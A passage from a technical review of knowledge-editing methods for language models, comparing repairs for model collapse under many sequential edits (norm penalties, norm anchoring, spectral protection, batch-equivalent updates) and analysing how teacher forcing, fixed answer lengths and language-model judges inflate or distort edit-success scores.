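Gupta and colleagues suspected two causes, overconfident edits and growing weights, and ENCORE has a remedy for each. The first is to stop the search for the target value once the new answer is the most probable one in every context, or a few steps later. The second is a penalty on the squared norm of the weight change, which adds one term to MEMIT's formula:

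W′ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ + μI)⁻¹

K₁ and V₁ again belong to the new facts, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the small example, μ = 1 lowers the second entry of the output from MEMIT's 5.17 to 4.57, further from the requested 6. The penalty keeps the weights smaller but makes the edit less accurate on the new fact.

The penalty also lowers the limit on total weight growth, though this limit still rises linearly with the number of updates. For a single fact, the limit on each update falls from ρ/(2√m) to ρ/(2√(m + μ)), where ρ is the largest gap and m is now the smallest eigenvalue of λC. With μ = 20, the value used for Llama-3-8B, each update is at most about 0.11ρ, even if m is close to zero.

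The experiment by Gupta and colleagues is one of the more informative because they tested the remedies both separately and together. The table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
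| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The penalty accounts for most of the gain in edit success, but with the penalty alone, the model's text was as repetitive as the ruined model's. Early stopping made the text varied again, but many edits were still lost. The two remedies evidently address different kinds of damage, one of which would have been missed with a single score.

Llama-3-8B needed both remedies to keep its average accuracy on MMLU and five language-understanding tasks through 10,000 edits, whereas for Llama-2-7B nearly all the benefit came from the penalty. GPT-2 XL needed little repair, since MEMIT alone still had an edit success of 94.0% after 10,000 edits, compared with 93.2% for ENCORE.

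Early stopping also tests whether overconfidence causes the loss of general ability. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average probability of an edited fact from 0.77 to 0.41 with MEMIT, from 0.75 to 0.33 with AlphaEdit and from 0.99 to 0.61 with EMMET. Edit success after 10,000 edits rose from 72.7% to 88.4% with AlphaEdit and from 85.0% to 93.0% with EMMET. General ability lasted longer with MEMIT and AlphaEdit but was no better with EMMET, even though the probability fell by about as much. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Stopping the search early also tends to leave the target closer to the old output, so it may help by shrinking the updates.

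The norm penalty did not help every editor either. On Llama-2-7B, adding the penalty to EMMET with μ = 20 left edit success about the same, but locality fell from 58.1% to 54.4% and general ability got worse. With μ = 100, edit success fell from 93.9% to 90.4% and general ability was no better than without the penalty. Gupta and colleagues leave the reason open, but EMMET's formula suggests one. Under the penalty, MEMIT's update can miss its target slightly, whereas EMMET's must still hit the target, so only its direction can change. In the 2 × 2 example with 4 and 1 on the diagonal of C, a strong penalty pushes the exact edit towards the one with C as the identity. The squared norm falls from 14.8 towards 9, but the unwanted change to the common key's output grows from 1.25 towards 2, so a smaller update can disturb ordinary text more.

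### Fixing the length of the target

Norm anchoring, the repair proposed in *Norm Anchors*, targets the suspected feedback between long target values and large weights. Before writing a fact, the editor rescales the target it has found, v̂, to a fixed length τ:

v′ = τv̂/‖v̂‖

For example, if v̂ is (3, 4) and τ is 2.5, the target becomes (1.5, 2). Liu and colleagues set τ to the typical (root-mean-square) length of 1,000 targets computed on the unedited model, which is about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-J.

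With C as the identity, an edit now changes the squared norm by (τ² − ‖v‖²)/‖k‖², where v is the old output. Once old outputs become longer than τ, edits shrink the weights instead of enlarging them. A new straight-line fit for the old outputs, with slope s and constant term b, and the same approximation of 1/‖k‖² by a constant q then give

average ‖Wₙ‖² ≈ (1 − qs) · average ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + q(τ² − b)

In their fits, qs lies between 0 and 1, so the squared norm settles near (τ² − b)/s. Like the exponential law, this limit depends on the fitted line continuing to hold.

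They added this step to four editors and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how many CounterFact edits had been made when the model collapsed, in runs of up to 20,877 edits.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, anchored | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
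| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse | 17,000 | no collapse |

Anchoring the targets delayed collapse for every editor on both models, which is the strongest evidence that growing targets contribute to collapse. But anchored MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits on Llama-3-8B, well before AlphaEdit did without anchoring. Only anchored AlphaEdit, which both limits the targets and protects earlier edits, lasted the whole run without collapsing. The results are consistent with runaway growth and interference between edits making each other worse.

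Anchoring had little effect on the success of individual edits, so weaker edits probably don't explain why it reduces the damage. When Liu and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to fresh copies of Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's edit success was 98.2% with or without anchoring, and AlphaEdit's was 99.0% with it and 98.0% without. Among the quarter of facts whose targets anchoring shortened most, MEMIT's generalization fell from 90.8% to 88.0%. The exact value of τ also mattered little, since values between 4.6 and 6.0 changed AlphaEdit's Score after 4,000 edits by less than a point.

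Anchoring prevented AlphaEdit's collapse but not the slower damage to neighbouring facts. The anchored version kept nearly all its edits on the full datasets. On Llama-3-8B, edit success was 98.0% after 20,877 CounterFact edits and 93.2% after 19,086 zsRE edits. But locality on CounterFact fell to 60.4%, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model and 86.6% after one anchored edit. Scores on most GLUE tasks remained stable, though the model got noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases.

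The same group also tested ENCORE one fact at a time on WikiBigEdit, a stream of real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base. An answer counted as correct only if it was the model's most probable one. ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 edits, and by 32,541 its edit success was 4.8%, compared with 76.8% when anchoring was added. ENCORE's penalty on each update had delayed the collapse but had not removed its cause.

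### Protecting the strongest directions

REVIVE, the repair from *Spectral Characterization*, tests whether collapse comes from damage to the strongest directions in the original weights. It splits each update into parts

αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ

where vⱼ is an input direction of the original matrix and uᵢ is an output direction, both ordered by singular value. It protects the first k directions, choosing the smallest k whose singular values add up to a set share of the total. Any part of the update with i ≤ k or j ≤ k is then deleted, and the editor applies the rest.

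The earlier matrix M has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). To protect its first direction, REVIVE removes everything but the 4 from an update with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). After the edit, the input (1, 0) still returns (10, 0).

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, REVIVE raised MEMIT's edit success from 62.3% to 95.6% and its locality from 48.1% to 62.2%. On zsRE, edit success rose from 0.08% to 83.5%. Llama-3 models edited with REVIVE kept about 86% of their original GLUE performance on average, while MEMIT alone reduced GLUE performance to nearly zero within 3,000 edits.

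REVIVE also stops most weight growth. Over 10,000 edits, MEMIT alone raised the norm of GPT-J's layer 3 matrix almost 200-fold, but adding REVIVE limited the increase to 55%. The study interprets this as evidence that damage to strong directions leads to weight growth. But deleting part of an update can never make it larger, so smaller updates could explain the benefit equally well. Deleting an equally large part along weak directions would help distinguish these explanations. REVIVE also worked well over a wide range of protected shares, which makes it practical but suggests that the exact boundary of the protected region is not critical.

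Norm anchoring prevented AlphaEdit's collapse without a rule for protecting strong directions, and REVIVE does not limit the length of a target. At least in some settings, then, a repair does not need to directly protect strong directions or directly limit target length. Both repairs slow weight growth, but EMMET's response to the norm penalty shows that slowing growth is not always enough.

REVIVE did far better than the trims tested in *Rethinking*, even though it also changes an update after the editor has computed it. One possible reason is that it removes both strong inputs and strong outputs. Another is that its 10,000 edits were made in batches of 100, so they required only 100 updates.

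### Solving for all the edits together

The batch-equivalent editor from *Rethinking* reconsiders earlier facts whenever it adds a new one. For a new key kₙ and target vₙ, the update is

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + λ₁(vₙ − Wₙ₋₁kₙ)kₙᵀAₙ⁻¹

where Aₙ = λ₂C + λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ). The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weigh new facts against existing ones, and Liu and colleagues set them to 1 and 15,000.

The two edits from the earlier example show the difference this makes. W starts as the identity, λ₂C is also the identity, and λ₁ is 1. The first edit's target is (2, 6) at the key (2, 1), and the second's is (1, 1) at the key (1, 0). The first update changes the second row of W to (1.67, 1.83). For the second edit, A₂ has rows (6, 2) and (2, 2), and the update changes the second row of W to (1.5, 2). Solving for both facts in one batch gives exactly the same row.

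The batch-equivalent editor's matrix returns (2, 5) for the first key and (1, 1.5) for the second. Standard MEMIT, which leaves the first key out of the calculation for the second edit, returns (2, 4.5) and (1, 1.33). It gets closer to the target for the new fact but does more damage to the old one. Its total squared error on the two requests is 2.36, compared with 1.25 for the batch-equivalent editor.

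After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had 91.3% edit success, but generalization was 49.0% and locality only 8.8%. MMLU accuracy fell two points to 70.5%, which could easily be chance, because all the reported MMLU scores are multiples of half a point, suggesting a test of about 200 questions.

The low locality score on Qwen3-8B partly reflects a strict test, which requires the original answer to be the model's single most probable one. Many unedited models fail it too. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GRACE scored only 21.6% on locality after 10,000 edits, even though it leaves the weights unchanged, and the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8%. The Qwen3-8B score was already down to 11.3% after 1,000 edits, but its later fall to 8.8% still means that about a fifth of the remaining correct answers disappeared.

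The batch-equivalent editor also changes two things: it includes earlier keys, and it takes its keys and targets from the original model. Only the second change distinguishes it from an editor that includes earlier keys and measures the gap on the current matrix. Given the same keys and targets, the two editors would produce the same weights.

The version that computes targets on the edited model partly separates the effects of the two changes. It reached 93.8% edit success on Qwen3-8B, compared with 89.7% when the same multi-layer procedure took its targets from the original model. Fixed targets are therefore not essential as long as the editor combines all the requests, at least on this model and over this number of edits.

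### When early edits help later ones

UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit normalise each edit's gradients using running estimates built from earlier edits, a technique called lifelong normalization. These estimates improve as edits accumulate. If one entry of the gradient varies around a stable average with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 4 independent gradients is typically off by 0.5, and one over 400 by 0.05. Later edits can therefore be scaled more accurately. *More Edits, More Stable* describes early edits as helping later ones, whereas with MEMIT they harm later ones.

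The long runs in *Norm Anchors* are evidence that these editors are stable, but not that they are accurate. After 19,086 zsRE facts were written into Llama-3-8B one at a time, edit success was 77.6% for UltraEdit, 81.6% for RLEdit and 0.95% for MEMIT. These scores are the share of answer tokens predicted correctly. On CounterFact, UltraEdit reached only 60.1% and RLEdit 65.4%. UltraEdit's locality was 43.9%, lower than a broken model's 50%, so its edits were pushing neighbouring facts towards the new answers. Yet its generation entropy was 559, close to the unedited model's 569, so the model had not collapsed.

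RLEdit's results also conflict. In *Rethinking*, it scored zero after 6,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also with one fact per update. The stricter scoring there cannot easily explain the difference between 81.6% and zero, so the cause is more likely the editor's training, its settings or the model version.

### Why reports on AlphaEdit disagree

Gupta and colleagues say AlphaEdit can handle about 3,000 edits. It failed after about 2,000 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Rethinking* and reached the collapse threshold at 4,000 on Llama-3-8B in *Norm Anchors*. These figures are closer than they look, because the Score in *Norm Anchors* fell from 81.8 at 1,500 edits to 52.9 by 4,000, and *Rethinking* uses a stricter scoring rule.

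Results at the end of longer runs vary much more. In the table, "about 20,000" means 20,877 edits for CounterFact and 19,086 for zsRE.

| Study | Model | Edits | Facts per update | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | zsRE edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 100 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 89.3 |
| *Spectral Characterization* | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 100 | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 |
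| *Norm Anchors* | Llama-3-8B | about 20,000 | 1 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| *Spectral Characterization* | GPT-J | 10,000 | 100 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 87.8 |
| *Norm Anchors* | GPT-J | about 20,000 | 1 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 86.1 |
| *Norm Anchors* | Qwen2.5-7B | about 20,000 | 1 | 58.4 | 69.0 | 97.3 |

The dataset explains part of the disagreement. After AlphaEdit was used to insert 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into Llama-3-8B, the model scored close to the level of a broken model. When the edits were 10,000 true facts from zsRE, the model retained about 90% of them.

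How long AlphaEdit lasts also depends on the model being edited. It lasted four times as long on GPT-J as on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, its summary Score was still 69 at the end of the CounterFact run, above the collapse threshold. A study that uses only Llama-3 will therefore make AlphaEdit look more fragile than one that uses Qwen.

Batch size is harder to judge, because the runs with one fact per update were also twice as long. On zsRE, the longer run was much worse than the shorter one for Llama-3-8B but almost as good for GPT-J. On CounterFact, batch size isn't needed to explain GPT-J's low final scores, because the collapse came at 17,000 edits, after the shorter run would have ended. The number of facts also seems to matter more than the number of updates. Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit lost its general ability after about 8,000 facts in batches of 100, or 80 updates. When it was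 edited one fact at a time, its edit scores collapsed after 4,000 updates. The two failures differ by a factor of two in the number of facts, but by a factor of 50 in the number of updates.

In Anand's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored near chance on MMLU after only 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, which remains an outlier. All of those edits still succeeded, so edit scores alone cannot rule out the same damage in the Qwen run from *Norm Anchors*. Anand also estimated C from a smaller sample, so AlphaEdit may have treated directions the model needs as if they were unused.

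Some disagreements persist even when the reported configurations match. Gupta and colleagues report an edit success of 96.5% for plain MEMIT after 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, while *Spectral Characterization* reports 0.08%. Differences in settings or code can evidently affect edit success as much as any repair, so comparing a repaired editor with an unrepaired one is reliable only when both are tested in the same experiment.

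## Taking the standard edit-success test apart

The scoring rule can affect measured edit success even more than an editor's settings or code. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues scored edits with the usual test and with one closer to ordinary use, and the results differed widely. They then changed one part of the test at a time to see how much each contributed to the difference.

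### How a wrong answer can score 75%

On question-answering datasets, the usual test uses teacher forcing. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer a question with "United States of America", where each word is one token, but the model's own answer is still "Canada". The table shows the scoring steps.

| Step | Answer text the model receives | Model's prediction | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
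| 1 | none | Canada | United | no |
| 2 | United | States | States | yes |
| 3 | United States | of | of | yes |
| 4 | United States of | America | America | yes |

The score is 3 out of 4, or 75%, although a user who asked the question would have read "Canada". The three correct tokens show only that the model can continue the country's name once given its beginning.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the two ways of producing an answer with a pair of formulas. Let x be the prompt, y₁, y₂, … the correct tokens and ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … the model's own. The model's j-th token is the v with the highest probability:

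teacher forcing: P(v | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

free generation: P(v | x, ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁)

If the model gets every token of the reference answer right under teacher forcing, it also produces the same tokens in free generation, because each token it adds to its own text is the correct one. The two procedures can therefore differ over the length of the reference answer only when the model gets at least one token wrong. In free generation, that error can change the rest of the answer.

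Yang and colleagues traced the use of teacher forcing to the published code of early methods, including ROME, and to the EasyEdit library. Later studies reused this code and its scoring. EasyEdit has since added the more realistic test as an option.

Many editors also use teacher forcing when fitting the model to the new text. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines edits that insert whole passages. The later parts of a passage look easy to predict even before the edit because the earlier parts contain clues to them, so the training loss can understate how much the model still has to learn.

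### QAEdit and the four parts of a test

Yang and colleagues built a dataset, QAEdit, from questions used to test language models in general. It has 19,249 questions: 3,610 from Natural Questions, which collects real Google searches; 11,313 from TriviaQA, a trivia collection; and 4,326 from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions from OpenAI. One question asks for the largest saltwater lake in India. Nearly half are about art, culture, history or politics.

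These sources lack some of what an editing test needs, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 identify the subject of each question and write a reworded version. They checked some of the rewordings by hand. To test locality, they paired each question with a random unrelated one from zsRE.

QAEdit uses the reference answers from its source datasets, so its edits are meant to insert true facts. The zsRE version in these experiments has false target answers, unlike the version with true answers described earlier.

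Their realistic test, called WILD, differs from the usual one in four parts.

| Part | Usual test | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question used for the edit | The question after a short instruction to answer it |
| Decoding | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Stopping rule | At the length of the reference answer | When the model itself ends its answer |
| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | A language model judges the answer correct or incorrect |

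The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the edited model's answer.

The main experiment tested FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, though MEND was not tested on Llama-3-8B. Average edit success was about 96% on the usual test, but with WILD it was only 38.9% on QAEdit and 43.8% on zsRE. The paper's abstract gives slightly different overall figures, 96.8% and 38.5%. Accumulated damage cannot explain the gap, because the experiment used only single edits.

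Most single edits also did little harm to other answers, even under WILD. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8B, locality fell from 98.2% on the usual test to 92.0% under WILD for ROME, and from 96.7% to 88.1% for MEMIT. It fell further for FT-M, from 91.7% to 61.0%.

### Changing one part at a time

For the controlled comparisons, Yang and colleagues made single edits to Llama-3-8B with 3,000 random QAEdit questions. The table combines their results for edit success, in percent. "Fixed" means the answer ends at the length of the reference answer.

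| Prompt | Decoding | Stop | Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Teacher forcing | Fixed | Token match | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Bare | Free | Fixed | Token match | 100 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Bare | Free | Fixed | Judge | 100 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Bare | Free | Model's own | Judge | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
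| Instruction | Teacher forcing | Fixed | Token match | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Instruction | Free | Fixed | Token match | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Instruction | Free | Fixed | Judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Instruction | Free | Model's own | Judge | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

With the bare prompt, ROME's score fell by only 1.8 points when free generation at a fixed length replaced teacher forcing. It fell by another 47.6 points when generation continued until the model ended it. FT-M's score could not fall at the first step, because FT-M got every token right under teacher forcing, but it fell by almost 80 points at the second.

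The effect of each change depends on the prompt. Averaged over the five editors, free generation lowered edit success by 4 points with the bare prompt and 19 with the instruction. Letting the model end its own answer lowered it by 61 points with the bare prompt and 20 with the instruction. Free generation lowers edit success more with the instruction because fewer answers are completely right, so teacher forcing masks more errors.

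The instruction also has opposite effects under the two stopping rules. When the output length was fixed, it lowered success for every editor, although unedited versions of Llama-3-8B usually do better with task instructions. When the model chose where to stop, the instruction raised success for every editor except GRACE. FT-M rose from 20.2% to 52.8%, probably because the question-and-answer format encourages a short answer.

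GRACE scored 41.2% under teacher forcing, but the judge accepted only 0.3% of its answers at fixed length. Adding the instruction evidently moved most inputs too far from GRACE's stored keys for its edits to apply, so the model got most of its teacher-forcing score without having the new answer.

Teacher forcing also raises the scores of unedited models. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, the unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% on zsRE under teacher forcing but 6.6% when the correct answer had to appear in the text it wrote.

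The scoring method made the smallest difference on average. Token matching gives partial credit to wrong answers, such as a date with the right month and the wrong year, whereas the judge accepts or rejects the whole answer. Switching from token matching to the judge lowered ROME's score by 1.3 points with the bare prompt and 6.8 with the instruction. WISE, which produced more partly correct answers, dropped by 6.5 and 11.0 points.

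### Two things teacher forcing gives away

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe fault of the usual test, and they count two separate leaks. Teacher forcing gives the model the content of the correct answer, and it also fixes the answer's length, because the scorer stops at the last reference token. Free generation at a fixed length removes only the first leak, so ROME's loss of only 1.8 points doesn't necessarily contradict their claim.

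Scoring only the start of an answer can hide errors that come later. One edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The reference answer was "April 1st", so a scorer that cuts the output to the length of the reference marks it fully correct.

For ROME, the leaked content adds 1.8 points with the bare prompt and 7.9 with the instruction, while the leaked length adds 47.6 and 22.7. The headline claim about teacher forcing is therefore right only if it counts the leaked length as part of teacher forcing. A study that switches to free generation but still cuts answers at the reference length keeps most of the inflation in these tests.

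*HoReN* (2026) lets edited models write freely, but only for as many tokens as the target has, and reports the share of tokens that match. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, ROME scored 96.7% under this procedure with a bare prompt. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, by contrast, cites Yang and colleagues and treats free generation from the prompt alone as a core measure.

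Results under a different scoring rule support this division between the two leaks. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* also tested GPT-J after MEMIT edits in batches of 16. Overall zsRE accuracy was 72.7% under teacher forcing. It was 62.9% when the model wrote 20 tokens freely and was marked correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the text, regardless of what else it wrote. The drop of about ten points is therefore closer to the drop from removing the leaked content than to the much larger drop from making the model stop on its own.

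### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues next wrote 1,000 facts into each model, one at a time, and tested all the facts after the last edit. For QAEdit, they chose questions that all three unedited models had answered incorrectly. The table gives edit success and locality under WILD, in percent.

| Editor | Llama-2-7B-chat, success | Llama-2-7B-chat, locality | Mistral-7B, success | Mistral-7B, locality | Llama-3-8B, success | Llama-3-8B, locality |
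|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 100 | 2.2 | 100 |
| WISE | 19.5 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

FT-M, the fine-tuning method, averaged 40.5%. Yang and colleagues give 9.3% as the average for the other methods, but their results show that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is 2.8%. Their average locality of 21.3% is also misleading because it depends mostly on GRACE, which does not change the weights. The other editors average about 4%.

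FT-M retained the most edits, but its average locality was about 9%, so it also changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

ROME and MEMIT failed even on the usual test, so scoring does not explain their failure. On QAEdit, ROME scored between 3% and 11% and MEMIT no more than 6%, far below what an unedited model typically scores under teacher forcing. The edits had broken the models, as one would expect from *Norm Anchors*, where MEMIT collapsed after 400 edits to Llama-3-8B.

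FT-M, a fine-tuning method, appears to handle a thousand edits well on the usual test but not on WILD. Its edit success on QAEdit was between 92% and 98% on the usual test, about twice its WILD score on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B and four times its WILD score on Llama-3-8B. The gap was widest on zsRE with Llama-3-8B, where FT-M scored 87.9% on the usual test and 1.3% on WILD.

Edit success can decline within the first hundred edits. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 QAEdit facts in five batches of 20. The first batch had high success at first but lost much of it as the other four followed, and new edits also became less successful.

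Larger batches help MEMIT and hurt FT-M, but neither editor reached 30% on 1,000 facts at any batch size. With 80 gigabytes of graphics memory, Yang and colleagues could test batches of up to 1,000 facts for MEMIT, 80 for FT-M and 16 for MEND. MEND scored zero at every batch size, even after only 100 edits. They attribute this to the network that computes MEND's weight changes, which was trained to edit the original model and cannot adapt once that model has changed.

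### When the right answer comes first

When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. It had evidently learned the new answer but did not stop after giving it once. WILD counts this as a failure because the judge's instructions list a repeated answer as incorrect. This leaves open whether such cases show a lack of knowledge or only a failure to end the text.

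The controlled comparison gives a rough way to separate the two. With the instruction in the prompt and the answer cut at the reference length, the judge accepted 78.3% of ROME's answers, 75.1% of FT-M's and 70.4% of MEMIT's. If everything after the first few words is harmless, these figures are better estimates of how often the edit worked than either the 91 to 94% under teacher forcing or the 53 to 56% under WILD. Ignoring the later text helps WISE only a little, at 48.2%, and does not help GRACE.

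Cutting the text introduces its own errors. The test can reject a correct reply that begins with "The answer is", because the cut comes before the answer. Cutting can also hide a contradiction, as in the April Fools' example. An application could easily remove a repeated name, but it could not reliably remove a false statement that follows a correct one.

Edited models fail to stop after the answer partly because of how researchers set up the edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, notes that earlier implementations left the end-of-sequence token out of the target answer. Standard fine-tuning includes this token, which marks the end of a text. Without it, editing doesn't teach the model to stop after the answer. The follow-up added the token for every method and again scored edits with WILD.

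With this change, FT-M retained 75.3% of 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 1.3% on Llama-3-8B in the earlier study. The token may account for much of the improvement, but the two studies used different versions of the model. On Mistral-7B, which both studies used, FT-M scored 41.1% with the token and 46.5% without it. Other settings may have differed, but the Mistral result doesn't suggest that the token alone solves the problem.

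The follow-up also shows that the model forgot earlier edits, which a stopping fault cannot explain. The researchers divided the 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct into five groups of 200. After the last edit, the success rates for the groups, from earliest to latest, were 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%. Every target ended with the same token, so the difference must come from later edits overwriting earlier ones.

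FT-M normally trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves on to the next. When the researchers instead cycled through all 1,000 facts repeatedly, still updating the weights after each one, success rose to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100% on Mistral-7B. A weight-editing method can therefore pass a test that uses free generation and natural stopping. But this schedule needs all the facts to be available together, so it avoids the hardest part of sequential editing.

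Other editors still fell well short after 3,000 zsRE edits, even with the end-of-sequence token and a batch size tuned for each method. The table gives edit success in percent under WILD.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 40.4 | 40.1 |

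WILD's treatment of text after a correct answer is thus a weakness in how it measures knowledge, especially for single edits, but it cannot explain most of the failures in long runs.

### How far to trust the judge

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the wording of the judge's instructions affects its decisions, and that a mismatch in length biases them. The reference answers in most editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to assess a response of up to 512. The researchers applied three scoring rules to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 zsRE questions.

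| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The judge scored the unedited model and AlphaEdit higher than exact matching did, as expected if it accepts correct answers that are worded differently. It scored RLEdit lower than exact matching did, which is harder to explain because a response that matches the reference exactly should also satisfy the judge. The judge either scored a longer version of the response or made mistakes.

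All three rules rank the editors in the same order, but teacher forcing makes them look much more alike. AlphaEdit leads UltraEdit by 6 points under teacher forcing, 20 under exact matching and 28 under the judge.

Subtracting the unedited model's score removes some of the inflation. AlphaEdit then gains about 50 points under both teacher forcing and the judge, but RLEdit gains 48 under teacher forcing and only 25 under the judge. Reporting the unedited score alongside the edited one is therefore useful, but it does not make teacher forcing reliable.

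Comparisons with human raters give a rough idea of how often judges go wrong. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* compared two language-model judges with human ratings of GPT-J's responses to 200 test examples after editing with several methods. The judges saw the first 24 tokens of each response. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the human ratings in 90 to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, but Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed in only 63 to 76%. Searching the text for the correct answer matched the human ratings in 88 to 92% of cases. GPT-4o-mini was not among the judges, so these figures do not directly measure its accuracy in WILD.

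Random errors at Qwen's rate could not explain ROME's drop from 95.4% to 47.8% when generation continued until the model ended it. The rule against repetition could explain part of the drop, because it affects exactly the responses that run on. GPT-4o-mini does not seem unusually strict about short answers, since it and token matching gave ROME almost the same score on the same fixed-length text.

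Searching a response for the correct answer avoids the need for a judge, but it can be too lenient with long responses, which WILD's judge may treat too harshly. One prompt in the human comparison asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he had worked in the Italian Parliament and, several sentences later, said he was born in Rome. The search counted this as a success. Such false matches became more common once responses passed about 30 tokens.

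## Other checks on what edit scores measure

WILD changes how answers are scored, but its questions still use nearly the same words as the edits. Other researchers test the same edits with different questions to check whether the model has learned a fact or only a response to one prompt.

### From question to sentence

Gupta and colleagues found that about 70% of successful zsRE edits failed when the model had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. In one example, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL set Martha Neumark's date of birth to 1904. The edited model answered a question about the date correctly but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in April 1869. Another edited model answered that Herb Pomeroy went to Harvard University but named Oxford University when completing a sentence.

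Gupta and colleagues argue that base models learn to continue text, so an edit in question form partly trains the model to answer questions. The zsRE generalization score cannot detect this problem, because the rewordings are also questions. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many facts they tested, so the 70% figure is a rough estimate. Some of the sentences also fit the edited answer poorly. For example, "was born on" should be followed by a full date, but the edit supplied only a year.

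### Adding "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models handle negation correctly. One CounterFact record changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They edited the model with either "is English" or "is not English", then had it complete a prompt ending in either "is" or "is not". They measured how often the model produced "English" in each of the four combinations, counting only exact matches. A high score therefore indicates failure when only the edit or only the test prompt contains "not".

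They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, writing 2,000 facts in batches of 100 and protecting earlier edits. The table gives MEMIT's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. MQuAKE is a dataset for multi-step reasoning, and Wiki-Counterfact is another collection of counterfactual edits.

| Edit | Test prompt | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is English | is | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
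| is English | is not | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| is not English | is not | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| is not English | is | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

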